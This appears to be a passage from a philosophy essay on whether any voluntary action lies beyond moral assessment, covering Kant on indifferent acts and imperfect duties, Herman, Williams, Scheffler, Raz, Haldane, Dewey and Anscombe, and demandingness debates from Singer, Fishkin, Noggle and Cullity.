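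The passages fit together if Kant uses "indifferent" in two senses. In the strong sense, an indifferent act has no relation to morality, like a sneeze or Aquinas's beard-stroking. No free act is indifferent in that sense, since every free act has a maxim. In the weak sense, an indifferent act is one that morality permits but does not command, such as choosing beer over wine. Kant uses the weak sense even in *Religion*. In another note there, he describes historical beliefs with no bearing on conduct as "adiaphora", the Greek term for indifferent things, and says everyone is free to hold them as they find edifying.

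*Religion* is mainly about character. Kant asks whether human beings are good or evil by nature, and he most wants to rule out a person who is neither. Suppose two shoppers buy the same wine for the same reason, but only one would put it back if they learned it was stolen. Both purchases are permissible. But one shopper places morality above their own tastes and the other doesn't, and Kant thinks everybody does one or the other. So a choice of drink can be morally indifferent even though the chooser's disposition is not.

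In *Religion*, Kant accepts that people who judge one another by observed conduct may speak of a middle ground between good and evil. In the Doctrine of Virtue, he gives virtue the value +*a*, vice −*a*, and a mere lack of virtue 0. This suggests that conduct can have the neutral value he denies to dispositions. This interpretation is a reconstruction, however, and the warning in *Religion* against a moral middle ground mentions actions as well as characters. Kant may also simply have become less strict by 1797.

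### Whether only another duty excuses not helping

Kant's example compares two drinks, but it doesn't settle whether the shopper may buy either one when the money could go into the charity's collection box. That depends on what Kant calls imperfect duties.

Kant thinks people have a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He leaves out one's own happiness because people inevitably want it, and he thinks a duty has to be a constraint. A duty to adopt an end doesn't specify exactly which actions to take for it. He says people must give up part of their own welfare for others, but no one can set a definite limit on how much, and each person has to judge what their own true needs are. He also says that a rule of sacrificing one's true needs for others would contradict itself if everyone followed it.

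Kant's argument against never helping doesn't fill this gap. As Galvin points out, it excludes one policy and leaves many others open, such as helping whenever possible, helping unless it is very burdensome, or helping friends more than strangers. Someone who refuses to help on one occasion has usually not decided never to help.

The dispute about which policy Kant had in mind depends largely on one sentence. After saying that these duties leave latitude, Kant adds that this is only permission to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love for one's parents limits love for one's neighbours in general, and not "permission to make exceptions from the maxim of the actions".

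Pauline Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann, whose rigorist reading Galvin describes and criticises, conclude from this that a person may decline to help only if another duty stands in the way or helping is impossible. In Kleingeld's example, someone may stop helping others for a while to study for exams, because developing one's talents is also a duty, but she must break off to help an injured hiker. According to Timmermann, the latitude lies in the choice of means. If two charities are equally effective, you may give to either, but "part with your money you must". He also argues that for Kant nothing that conflicts with moral value has any value, so the pleasure of the wine can't count as a reason for keeping the money.

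Galvin defends the latitudinal reading, on which people may sometimes decline to help just because they want to do something else. He thinks Timmermann's argument about value is circular. The pleasure of wine loses its value only if drinking it conflicts with duty, and drinking it needn't conflict with a duty to help that includes some freedom to refuse. A policy of helping often but not always also seems to pass Kant's test. If everyone followed it, I might need help and not get it, but Galvin argues that willing this risk is very different from willing that nobody ever help me.

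His best argument is that the rigorist reading leaves no real latitude. If studying is the weightier duty, the student has to study, so she isn't exercising a permission. The choice of means doesn't distinguish imperfect duties either, since someone who owes five dollars may pay in cash or by cheque but can't settle the debt with one dollar. The duty to help seems to be special because it leaves open how much to do as well as how to do it, and Kant says so repeatedly.

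Galvin adds that rigorism would make duty present at every waking moment. Timmermann thinks there are probably many situations in which nothing a person could do would fulfill an imperfect duty, so they may do as they like. Galvin finds this wildly implausible, at least for people in rich countries, who can nearly always help someone or improve themselves. A life in which duty is always present sounds much like the "cruel restriction" Kant complained of in his lectures.

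But Galvin is less convincing about the disputed sentence. He takes Kant to mean that people who use their latitude haven't abandoned the duty, and treats love of parents as an example. He also argues that Kant would have used the German word *nur* ("only") if he had meant that only another duty can limit the duty to help, and that the word is absent. But the sentence does contain *nur*, including in the German that Galvin quotes in another note. In one draft, Kant says that an imperfect duty makes it necessary to do as much as is possible in the circumstances. Galvin concedes that this is very hard to reconcile with his reading, but gives it little weight because Kant left the passage out of the published book.

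Kant's account of merit doesn't settle the question either. He says that fulfilling an imperfect duty earns merit, and that failing to fulfil one isn't culpable unless the person makes a principle of it. Galvin infers that a single refusal isn't impermissible. But in Thomas Abbott's translation, Kant calls the failure a "transgression" and shortly afterwards defines a transgression as any action contrary to duty, so an act might be contrary to duty without being culpable. A latitudinarian can answer that refusing once, as part of a policy of helping often, isn't a failure to fulfil the duty.

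Galvin doesn't claim that either reading is certain. The rigorist reading fits the disputed sentence better, while the latitudinal reading fits better with Kant's many remarks about how much is left to each person's judgement and with his contempt for people who see duties everywhere.

### The two readings applied to the errand

The readings agree about most of what the shopper might do.

| What the shopper does | Rigorist reading | Latitudinal reading |
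|---|---|---|
| Takes wine instead of beer at the same price | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gives to one of two equally effective charities | Permissible | Permissible |
| Keeps the money to repay a debt due that day | Required | Required |
| Keeps the money for a better bottle, having helped others often | Wrong | Permissible |
| Passes every box because of a policy of never helping | Wrong | Wrong |

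A rigorist need not condemn the whole dinner. Kant recognises an indirect duty to look after one's own welfare, because he thinks poverty and pain tempt people to do wrong. That duty would excuse buying food and perhaps a modest drink, but hardly the better bottle.

The latitudinal reading makes some acts harder to judge. Two shoppers may walk past the same charity box to buy the same wine, yet only one acts permissibly, because only one has really made other people's happiness an end. An observer couldn't tell them apart, and the shoppers themselves might not know which of them acts permissibly, since Kant thinks people can't be certain of their own motives. Someone who always has a reason for not giving today may sincerely believe that they have adopted the end. Galvin accepts that people can misjudge how much they should do, and remarks that a five-dollar cheque from Elon Musk to Oxfam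 would hardly count as beneficence.

On both readings, passing the box is subject to moral assessment. The readings differ on how often actions turn out to be permissible, which affects how strict Kant's ethics is but not which actions it assesses.

### Herman on duties that continue

The rigorists and Galvin both ask whether a person must help on a given occasion. Barbara Herman, an American philosopher who works on Kant, thinks this question leaves out much of what duties involve. In *Duty and Deontology*, she rejects the "one and done" picture, on which a person picks a permissible option and then has nothing more to do morally until the next choice.

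Herman finds this picture in theories that weigh reasons and in Scanlon's contractualism. Such theories can show that making a deceitful promise is wrong, but not what it takes to make a promise responsibly. For Herman, a duty requires continuing attention to something of value. In the duties she discusses, this is people's agency, meaning their capacity to act for reasons and take responsibility for how their lives go.

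One of Herman's examples is a visit to the dentist. The patient has already consented to the treatment, and the pain will be the same whether or not the dentist talks. But a good dentist says what is about to hurt and asks the patient to speak up if it becomes too much. Herman thinks the dentist has a duty, not just a reason, to give the patient a say throughout, because prior consent can't cover everything that may happen. If the patient is tired of talking towards the end and just wants the procedure over, the dentist stops asking, out of the same respect for what the patient wants.

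Promises work in a similar way. Suppose the shopper has promised to bring a bottle to a friend's dinner. On Herman's account, a promise can give someone else limited authority over what one does, so it calls for more than delivery. On the "one and done" picture, by contrast, the shopper's duty ends when they hand over the bottle. If the shop might be closed, Herman's account implies that the shopper should say so in advance. If the friend knows of another shop nearby, the friend should mention it, since they both now share responsibility for the promise. Even the choice between beer and wine may matter, because some guests may not drink one of them.

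Herman concludes that "perfect" and "imperfect" describe elements of a duty, not two separate kinds of duty. She finds open-ended requirements even in the duty to keep promises, which is supposed to be a perfect duty, one that specifies exactly what to do. Our duties concerning the human body include strict limits on injuring people and a looser requirement to look after health. Our duties concerning speech include a strict or nearly strict rule against lying but allow discretion about what to reveal. Herman thinks the strict element doesn't always take priority, since protecting someone's privacy can sometimes justify breaking a promise or not telling the truth. Galvin and the rigorists both hold that a perfect duty takes priority over an imperfect one.

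Herman also considers someone who has helped a neighbour today and doesn't want to help again tomorrow. The neighbour has no claim to more help, but Herman says the helper should still talk to the neighbour about the limits of what they can offer, and perhaps help to find somebody else. Stopping without a word is a moral failing, even though stopping may be permissible. She also argues that respect is part of what helping people requires, so a welfare office that subjects them to long waits and intrusive questions falls short in the help itself, rather than doing one thing right and another wrong.

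Herman's examples make a duty that is never quite finished less oppressive than the tyranny Kant warned of. Giving someone a small birthday present needs no prior discussion, although giving them a puppy does. A conversation can bring a duty to an end, and other people can take on part of the work. But she accepts that nobody may fully know a duty in advance, and that people may turn out to be responsible for more than they first thought. This gives up some of the definiteness that makes short lists of duties attractive. The rule against taking the food bank's cash box is still clear, but someone who has promised to volunteer there can't be sure from the start what the promise will involve.

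Herman doesn't claim that every act engages a duty. She grants that what people do to their bodies doesn't always raise concerns about agency, but adds that "it is always a fair question whether it does". A shopper could agree that this is a fair question to ask about buying a bottle of wine, and find that the answer is almost always no.

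## Whether any voluntary action lies beyond moral assessment

Herman thinks it is always fair to ask whether an act engages a duty, even if the answer is usually no. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British philosopher who distrusted moral theories in general, thought that in some situations asking is a mistake. He meant cases like a man rescuing his wife, his best-known example, rather than trivial choices like wine or beer.

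### One thought too many

A man on the deck of a ship can save only one of two drowning people. One is his wife, and he saves her. The American legal philosopher Charles Fried tried to show that this need not be unfair to the other person. As Daniel Callcut explains the argument, Fried supposed that impartial considerations favour neither of the two, so chance may settle the matter. Whose spouse is on deck is also a matter of chance, since the stranger's could as easily have been there. Saving his wife is therefore no more unfair than holding a lottery.

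Williams replied, in an essay he included in *Moral Luck* (1981), that the man's wife might hope his motivating thought, fully spelled out, was that she was his wife. If he also thought that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he had "one thought too many". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams held that the real justification for the rescue lies in her place in the man's life and has nothing to do with impartial standards.

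Nobody in this dispute thinks the man did wrong, but they disagree about whether it makes sense to call his act permissible. If it doesn't, then moral assessment doesn't properly apply to at least one momentous voluntary act.

### How obligations multiply

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), gives a more general reason for limiting the role of morality. He uses "ethical" broadly, for the many kinds of consideration that bear on how to live. "Morality", which he also calls the morality system, is one way of organising these considerations, with obligation and blame at the centre. He regards Kant as its purest representative but thinks that almost everyone holds some part of it.

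Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and a unique chance to do a great deal for an important cause comes up at the same hour. You may reasonably decide to break the promise. But you are open to blame for breaking an obligation, and within the morality system only a more stringent obligation can be counted on to cancel the blame. So you have to claim that you were obliged to help the cause, on the principle that "only an obligation can beat an obligation". Within the system, each particular obligation must also come from a general one. You have no general obligation to do everything you can for your causes, so you end up inventing an obligation to assist important causes on especially favourable occasions.

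Williams says that obligations like this remain after the occasion has passed, ready "to provide work for idle hands". On a free evening, someone who accepts them may start to think that they ought not to waste time on anything they are not obliged to do. To see a film, they would then need an obligation that outranks the others, and the only one available is a duty to themselves, which Williams considers fraudulent. He claims only that this line of thought can gain a footing, not that it must.

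Rigorist readers of Kant do hold this view, since they think a person may decline to help only when another duty stands in the way. Williams also accuses Ross of treating other ethical ideas as obligations. For example, wanting to return a kindness is a sign of good character, but Ross lists gratitude as a duty. A theory that recognises pro tanto reasons can avoid the trouble, because the chance to help the cause may outweigh the promise. Williams himself thinks this is the cleaner explanation. On his account, obligations exist so that people can rely on others, above all not to kill, assault or interfere with them, and to help in an emergency. Obligations usually come first when people decide what to do, but they need not.

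The argument therefore counts against a morality made up entirely of obligations, but it doesn't show that some voluntary acts escape assessment, because not every moral verdict is that someone has an obligation. Williams grants that some moral conclusions are only that you may do something. He thinks even these are in a sense "governed by the idea of obligation", because you reach them by asking whether you are under one and deciding that you aren't. If he is right, someone who calls an evening at the cinema permissible is already assessing it in the morality system's terms, by asking whether they have an obligation.

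Williams doesn't want to shrink ethics, however, and he extends it to some involuntary acts. He gives the example of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks it would be obtuse to tell the driver not to feel bad because he wasn't to blame. Under the morality system, the driver's feeling counts as regret, which is no more a moral feeling than a bystander's sadness at the accident. Williams holds that it matters in itself that the driver did it. So he would object even to the terms of the question whether every voluntary act falls within morality, because he thinks some involuntary acts have great ethical weight and some voluntary ones need no moral permission.

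### Scheffler on unspoken limits

In *Human Morality*, Scheffler argues against people who hope to make a strict moral theory acceptable by limiting it to part of life. He thinks they should argue instead that morality's demands are moderate. Williams's rescue case is an obstacle to Scheffler's view that morality is pervasive, because the rescue looks like an act that should not be morally assessed.

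Scheffler replies that the example has this effect only if one accepts what he calls the strong assumption, that whoever classifies an act as permissible must also hold that the person doing it should be moved, at least in part, by the thought of its permissibility. If that were true, a pervasive morality would add one thought too many to everything people did. But the assumption is implausible. A rescue can be permissible even if the rescuer never considered whether it was, just as a sentence can be grammatical even if the speaker never considered its grammar. This also answers much of Williams's complaint about verdicts of permissibility, because an observer may apply the verdict afterwards even if the person never asked whether the act was permissible.

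Raz reports that Scheffler lists five ways in which moral considerations can enter into someone's thinking. The unreflective shopper, who would have put the bottle back on learning that it was stolen, satisfied the least explicit of these. The husband who dives in thinking only of his wife can satisfy it too. Suppose he could have reached her in time only by pulling a lifejacket off a child. If he would have held back once he saw this, then morality limited what he was prepared to do, even though no moral thought crossed his mind. His wife seems to have no grounds for complaint about this.

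A follower of Williams might answer that even an unspoken readiness to stop is a reservation in the husband's love. Perhaps it is, but few people would want to be loved without that reservation. If a man would drown a child for his wife's sake, other people have good reason to care about more than his devotion to her.

### Raz's doubts

Raz agrees with Scheffler on most points but thinks Scheffler's argument stops too soon. In his example, parents teach their children music out of delight and never think of duty. The example also matters for Williams's case, because many people would say that the husband had a duty to save his wife, not just permission. If people could fulfil a duty properly only by acting from a sense of duty, Scheffler's reply would fail in the case it was meant for. The example of the parents suggests that people can fulfil a duty properly from other motives, and so that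 the reply succeeds.

Raz also asks whether acting for explicitly moral reasons must at least be acceptable, even if morality doesn't require it. A second husband might pause on deck, conclude that he is morally permitted to save his wife, and then save her. He meets all of Scheffler's conditions, yet she has some reason to be hurt. Callcut reads Williams as pointing to a tension between the ideals of love and morality. On that reading, the second husband has done everything morality requires but has failed at love.

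A defender of pervasiveness can say that how a man thinks about his wife is itself open to moral assessment, and that one who consults the rules before diving in to save her has fallen short morally although he has broken no duty. On this view, "one thought too many" is a moral criticism. Williams would call it an ethical criticism instead, because he reserves "moral" for the system of obligation and blame. Much of his disagreement with Scheffler on this point is therefore about vocabulary.

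Raz's other complaint is harder to answer. Scheffler says that moral considerations bear on any conceivable action but doesn't say what makes a consideration moral. Some people think they have a duty to develop their own musical talents, and for them an hour at the piano clearly falls within morality. Others deny that anyone can have moral duties to themselves, and may see no moral considerations in it. Raz warns that people who understand morality differently from Scheffler may be able to avoid some of Scheffler's conclusions.

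Williams may also have had a broader concern. In *Integration and authority* (2018), Smyth notes that most contemporary Kantians think they have decisively answered the objection about the wife. Smyth argues that Williams mainly wanted to know how a moral theory could fit into a recognisably human life, not how people should think in emergencies. On this interpretation, Scheffler's reply is sound but answers a narrower question, because a husband could meet Scheffler's conditions all his life and still wonder why morality should override his other concerns.

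Williams's most famous example about morality's authority presupposes that morality has a wide scope. A painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandons his obligations to his family because he finds painting more important. Williams thinks people have deep reasons to be grateful that not everyone always respects morality. The example is interesting only because morality condemns what the painter did and some people are nevertheless glad he did it, so it would lose its point if his decision lay outside morality.

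### Haldane on the human good

John Haldane's *Is Every Action Morally Significant?* (2011) begins with a sceptic who accepts the idea of the conduct of life but can't find a distinctively moral part of it. Haldane suggests that the moral part is hard to pick out because it is everywhere. He argues that every human action is morally significant, not just that it may be. He holds that all reasons for action ultimately concern promoting or protecting the human good. Some are stronger or more urgent than others because they bear on that good in a different way, to a greater extent or more immediately, not because they belong to a separate moral category. On this view, pulling a child out of the traffic and choosing a decent wine for dinner differ enormously in importance, but the reasons for them are of the same basic kind.

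Haldane, who draws heavily on Aquinas, goes further than Scheffler, since Scheffler holds that most acts are merely permissible and Haldane thinks that every act matters. He agrees with Scheffler that this implies nothing about how demanding morality is, and he doesn't require people to think about the human good before or after they act. They may take for granted that what they are aiming at is worth having, much as someone who speaks to a stranger takes certain things about the stranger for granted. Actions can also be assessed in non-moral ways, for example as efficient, ingenious or timely. Aquinas remarks that people call a man a good robber when his methods suit his purpose.

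Haldane and Williams reach different conclusions, but both deny that moral reasons form a special class with a special force. Williams argues that someone may conclude "I must do this" for the sake of art or self-protection just as firmly as for ethical reasons. He concludes that moral obligation is only one consideration among many, while Haldane counts all the considerations as moral.

Williams and Haldane disagree about whether every reason comes down to the human good. Williams describes a man called Henry, for whom completing his stamp collection matters more than almost anything, though even Henry can see that it isn't important in itself. Haldane could plausibly reply that the hobby is a small part of Henry's flourishing, and that this gives him his reason to buy the stamp. It is harder to say this of someone who puts out water for hedgehogs in a drought, because their reason seems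 to be that the hedgehogs are thirsty, even if, as Haldane might answer, caring about animals is part of a good human life.

Haldane's view also removes the question of authority. If every reason is a moral reason, the moral verdict on an act already reflects every reason, so nothing can outweigh it. This leaves no room to ask whether Williams's painter was morally wrong but still justified, a question that Scheffler leaves open and most people seem to understand. Haldane can show that morality covers every voluntary action partly because he uses "moral" for much of what other people would call worthwhile or sensible.

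*On the Range or Scope of [Moral] Action*, an essay that also starts from Aquinas, has a similar difficulty. It argues that whether engineers can build a bridge across a gorge is a practical question, but whether they should is a moral one. Since every deliberate choice answers the question "what ought I to do now?", it concludes that no choice is non-moral. Its final example is its own audience at a seminar in honour of a friend, each of whom made a moral judgement in deciding that it was good to attend. But a chess player deciding whether to move the bishop also asks what they ought to do now, so the fact that every choice involves an "ought" doesn't show that the "ought" is always a moral one.

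### Dewey, Miller and Anscombe

The American philosopher John Dewey defended a wide scope for morality without claiming that every act matters. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that people act mostly from habit and that their habits are closely connected, so changing one usually means changing others. An act that seems trivial may affect a person's character, and may therefore need moral scrutiny at some point. Nobody need think twice about any one glass of wine after work, but the habit may gradually affect how patient someone is with their children at bedtime. Dewey thought it useful to distinguish moral from non-moral acts for the purposes of the moment, but he called it a "fatal error" to treat the distinction as fixed, with some acts permanently exempt.

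In *How Ecology Can Edify Ethics*, Lantz Fleming Miller (2018) interprets this passage as placing all deliberate acts within the scope of morality, and admits that the interpretation is unorthodox. Miller then extends Dewey's point about the connections among one person's habits to the connections among everything people do. Ecology shows that small causes can have large effects. A half-extinguished match thrown from a car can burn down a forest, and buying one brand of chocolate instead of another may support child labour. Miller concludes that morality covers every deliberate act, including picking up a nickel from the pavement and wiggling a finger.

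The examples don't support this conclusion equally well. The match and chocolate examples show that some acts that look trivial aren't, which is weaker than showing that no act is trivial. The finger example depends on a different argument. Miller says that a philosopher might wiggle a finger as an experiment in free will, perhaps even out of duty, but that someone who does it for hours for no reason is wasting time needed for duties such as developing their talents. This argument persuades only people who already accept such duties.

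Miller's practical argument is stronger. Since nobody knows in advance exactly which acts are trivial, it is worth training oneself to notice when a small choice might matter. Miller thinks this would soon become quick and habitual, and would feel more like freedom than like living in a moral prison.

Miller uses a dispute over having children to show that the scope of morality is worth arguing about. Seana Shiffrin, David Benatar and Christine Overall have all treated bringing a person into existence as an act that can be morally judged. But the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1990 that asking whether human reproduction has moral value makes no more sense than asking whether digestion does. On her view, as Miller reports it, the moral questions concern how people treat the child once it is born. If she was right, the debate over the morality of procreation makes no sense.

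The comparison doesn't work as it stands. Digestion goes on by itself, as pregnancy largely does, but people can often decide whether to have a child. That decision is more like the decision to eat, which can be wrong, for example if the food belongs to someone who is starving. Anscombe can hardly have thought that voluntary acts in general are exempt from moral assessment, since, as Haldane points out, she discussed supposedly neutral acts in another essay, such as picking a dandelion while out walking, and defended the view that every human action is good or bad.

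Perhaps her point about reproduction was that having children is such an ordinary part of human life that nobody should have to justify it. This would resemble Williams's point about the wife, and it has some force. But an act that normally needs no justification may need one in some circumstances. A couple who know that any child of theirs would die in agony within weeks face a moral question about whether to conceive.

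### Permissible, or outside morality

Suppose two people agree that the shopper may buy either beer or wine, but one says the choice is morally permissible and the other says morality does not apply to it. Their disagreement resembles the difference between a court that finds in a defendant's favour and one that declares it has no jurisdiction. The defendant goes home in both cases, but new evidence could change only the first court's decision.

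Changing the facts of a case is also a good way to find out what someone means by calling an act non-moral. Most people would call growing a beard non-moral, but a firefighter's breathing mask may not seal over a beard, and his colleagues may depend on him to follow them into a burning building. Someone who agrees that he ought to shave has accepted that growing a beard is subject to moral assessment. The same method works for any voluntary act, because people can promise not to do it. Even humming, which is harmless, would be wrong for someone who had promised his daughter not to hum through her wedding.

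So no kind of voluntary act is beyond moral assessment. People who want morality to have a narrower scope can still say that humming lies outside morality until a promise brings it in. But when no moral reason bears on the humming, it is hard to see how this differs from calling it permissible. Either way, no one may blame the person for humming, and the person need not stop and think about it first. Scheffler is right about scope, then, but his claim is modest for acts of this sort.

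Whether we call an act permissible or outside morality matters more when somebody has argued that the act is wrong. Benatar argues that it is always wrong to bring a child into existence. If reproduction, like digestion, is outside morality, his question makes no sense and parents can ignore him. If having children is merely permissible, someone has to show where his argument goes wrong. Declaring an act outside morality avoids that work, which makes it suspicious, because the only way to know that no moral reason counts against an act is to consider the reasons people have offered.

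Miller's historical examples are less clear than they seem. Miller says that slavery and needless cruelty to animals once fell outside the scope of morality and later came within it. A defender of pervasiveness would say that they were always wrong and that people failed to see it. Calling them non-moral may have helped people avoid the question, but calling them permissible would have worked just as well, and slaveholders in the American South argued at length that slavery was right. Miller also suggests that what societies once condemned as sodomy has moved the other way and become morally neutral. But someone who stops condemning sex between men has changed their verdict from "forbidden" to "permissible", and may still think it wrong for one partner to deceive the other.

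People who insist that their drinking or their love life has nothing to do with morality may instead mean that it is nobody else's business. Williams remarks that "not everyone can or should sustain every complaint", and that the morality system hides this by treating everyone as if they had the power to make a citizen's arrest. An act can be open to criticism without everyone being entitled to criticise it. If the shopper is drinking too much, a close friend may say so, but the shopper can tell a stranger in the queue who says the same thing to mind their own business, even though the stranger may be just as right about the drinking.

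## Whether a duty to help leaves any actions free

Humming normally needs no moral justification, because no moral reason counts for or against it. But most of what people do uses time or money that could have helped somebody else. If people have even a mild duty to help, they therefore have a moral reason against many ordinary purchases and pastimes. Most deontologists accept such a duty, so they share with consequentialists the problem of keeping part of life free from moral demands.

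### Singer's two principles

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) wrote about the refugees from a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping the nine million refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the rest of the world had so far given about £65 million. People in rich countries regarded giving as charity, admirable but optional, while Singer argued that not giving was wrong.

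Singer's strong principle is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. It requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent. His weaker principle applies only to very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant, so a person may stop giving much sooner. Singer thinks the weaker principle is enough to condemn buying new clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. The same reasoning seems to apply to buying a bottle of wine.

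Singer illustrates the weaker principle with a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer holds that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could help and are doing nothing. He rejects the argument that, since £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees, nobody owes more than £5, because not everybody is giving £5.

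Singer's principles are narrower than act-consequentialism because they concern preventing bad things, not doing as much good as possible. He says his argument would not apply in a world without serious preventable suffering, where people could spend their evenings as they liked. He also allows that some acts may be good to do but not wrong to omit, perhaps including making others as happy as possible. In the actual world, though, he concludes that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. How much freedom his principles leave therefore depends largely on how many people need help.

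### Fishkin's accumulation problem

*The Limits of Obligation* (1982), by the American political theorist James Fishkin, centres on this dependence on numbers. Fishkin starts from three assumptions that he takes to be part of ordinary morality. The first is minimal altruism, which requires people to prevent a great harm, such as a death, when they can do so with only a minor sacrifice. The second is a cutoff for heroism, a limit on how much morality can require anyone to sacrifice. The third is a "robust zone of indifference", meaning that a substantial part of what anyone does is a matter of free personal choice. These assumptions fit together well when people rarely need rescuing, as in a village where somebody falls into a pond every few years.

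Suppose that someone earning $50,000 a year gets a letter asking for $50, 0.1 per cent of their income, to treat 25 people with an infection that would otherwise blind them. Minimal altruism requires the gift. The next letter makes an equally good case for 25 other people, so minimal altruism requires that gift too. After 500 letters, these small gifts add up to $25,000, half the person's income.

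As the gifts mount up, each takes a larger share of the person's remaining money, but the share grows slowly. After 499 gifts the person still has $25,050, and another $50 is only 0.2 per cent of that. If 0.1 per cent was too small a cost to excuse refusing the first request, 0.2 per cent hardly excuses refusing the last.

Giving away half of one's income is probably above the cutoff for heroism. But requests can eliminate the zone of free choice without requiring anything heroic. If each letter asked for an hour of work instead of $50, the total would be nearly ten hours a week. Many people spend that long on a hobby, but someone who owed those hours to strangers would lose several evenings a week, and 500 more letters would take most of the remaining evenings.

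Fishkin finds that obligations accumulate in this way even under Singer's weaker principle, according to *Limits of Obligation?* (2014), a student reading guide from Northwestern University and Carnegie Mellon University. He admits he has no "defensible solution".

The obvious way to leave more actions free is to let people give their own interests more weight, as Samuel Scheffler's prerogative does. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, calculates how much weight they would need. Suppose that learning the guitar is a quarter as important to someone as their own eyesight, and that the lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that blinds people, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money would save the sight of at least 2,500 people. If one person's sight counts as one unit, others lose 2,500 units if the person takes the lessons, and the person loses a quarter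 of a unit by giving them up. Scheffler's formula therefore permits the lessons only if it multiplies the person's own loss by at least 10,000. A multiplier that large would also permit someone to refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire that was about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car. Noggle concludes that a duty weak enough to permit the guitar lessons would hardly require anyone to help at all.

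### Denying the duty

The simplest response is to reject minimal altruism. Davis (2024) defends a "minimalist" answer, on which people have no obligation to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken one on. He doubts that moral intuitions are good evidence on this question, and he thinks that without them the popular moderate position loses its support, leaving a choice between a very demanding duty and none. He also thinks the minimalist answer is compatible with some descriptions of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to find out how they can do the most good and then do it. Someone can urge others to give without claiming that they owe it.

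The libertarian theories of Nozick and Narveson reach a similar conclusion. Kagan replies to such minimal views that if I can save someone's life without sacrificing anything, surely I must. Davis would presumably not accept this intuition as evidence. But anyone who sets it aside must also set aside the intuition that people's evenings are their own, which draws many people to minimalism. Davis's scepticism weakens the case for minimalism as well as the case against it, so minimalism needs an independent argument, such as one from rights.

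If there is no duty to give, it is permissible to throw away all 500 letters. That doesn't make throwing them away morally neutral, because the gifts would have saved people's sight. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, argues that "duty" and "requirement" may be the wrong words for what well-off people should do about severe poverty, but insists that reducing it is morally imperative. On that view, the choice is still a moral one even if we stop calling it a duty.

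### Capping the total

Most moderates keep the duty and limit how much it can require in total. Liam Murphy proposes that nobody has to do more than their fair share would be if everyone did theirs. If 100 equally well-off people could answer the 500 letters between them, each would owe five gifts, and a person who had made five could ignore the rest. Richard Arneson, in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* (2004), objects with a case that Noggle retells. A hundred people are drowning, and each of a hundred bystanders has a life preserver to throw. Only Mel throws hers. On Murphy's view, she may then walk away while ninety-nine people drown, although she could throw the other life preservers too.

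In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity limits the duty to help by appealing to the goods that people should help each other obtain. Suppose that Mary and her long-lost sister Jane want to find each other, and that you could reunite them by sending Mary an email address. It seems you ought to send it. But nobody can be required to help someone get something that would be wrong for them to have. So it can't be wrong for Mary to have her sister's company, or for people to have friendships, happiness and control over their own lives. Cullity concludes that a duty to help cannot require people to give these things up.

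This argument justifies having friends better than it justifies spending any particular amount on them. Mary may be justified in staying close to her sister and still be wrong to fly across the world to see her every month when the fares could have saved hundreds of people's sight. But the argument gives a reason to limit the duty to help that doesn't depend on people's dislike of giving, because it rests on the same concern for others' lives that supports the duty.

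Cullity measures a person's sacrifice over their whole life. Once the total is so large that giving more would deprive them of the goods that make a life go well, it isn't wrong for them to stop. If that total averages 10 per cent of income, the person with 500 letters must answer 100 and may refuse the other 400.

Noggle objects that someone who has reached such a cap could then ignore a child drowning in a shallow pond. Cullity answers that they can rescue the child and deduct the cost of the ruined trousers from next month's donation, but this assumes that they still owe something next month. Noggle imagines people who don't, such as a volunteer who has spent twenty years with Médecins Sans Frontières, or a firefighter whose injuries in a rescue have permanently deprived her of much that makes life good. Cullity denies that people have a moral account in which past sacrifices add up until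 they owe nothing more, and says he is assessing a person's continuing policy. But if past sacrifices don't count, the 500 letters become overwhelming again, and if they do, someone can reach the point of owing nothing more. The firefighter is the harder case for him, because her loss already exceeds the cap and no policy about spending can undo it.

Even if the cap works, it makes the other 400 gifts supererogatory rather than morally neutral. They would no longer be duties, but each would still save the sight of 25 people, so sending it would be better than not sending it.

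### Helping as a lasting commitment

Noggle thinks any line between required and optional giving will have the same fault, so he doesn't use one. He treats helping as an imperfect duty, drawing on Kant without claiming to interpret him. He adds that other people's welfare must be what he calls an ultimate end, one that is central to a person's life in the way their child's welfare is, and not a trivial end like reading the cereal box at breakfast.

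He works out what this requires by asking how we tell whether people are serious about their other ends. Suppose Amy says that restoring her old car and touring Europe matter equally to her. She needn't divide her money equally between them, and she may leave the car alone for a year. But if she never spends anything on it and keeps upgrading her tour from hostels to expensive hotels, we stop believing her. If she meant what she said, she would travel more cheaply and put some of the savings into the car.

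Noggle suggests that a moderately affluent person committed to helping others might give about a tenth of their income, the traditional tithe, while the very poor would give much less and the rich much more. He thinks most affluent Westerners fall far short of this. Throwing away a particular charity appeal is usually permissible, because one refusal doesn't show that a person has dropped the commitment. Ignoring a child drowning in a pond would show this, however much the person had already given, so Noggle can say that helping is never "over and done with".

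This view explains the pond better than a cap does, but it makes the letters harder to explain. Noggle says that a commitment to others' welfare will respond to emergencies and "golden opportunities". If saving a child's life at the expense of muddy clothes is a golden opportunity, it is hard to see why saving the sight of 25 people for $50 isn't one, and such offers arrive every day. He could reply that passing up a rare opportunity reveals more about a person's commitments than passing up one of many. That is true of Amy, who shows little by skipping one of a hundred sales of car parts. But it would also mean that if a child were drowning in every pond on the way to work, a person could walk past some of them. Singer would say that walking past any of them is unacceptable, and Noggle would have to disagree or explain why the letters are different.

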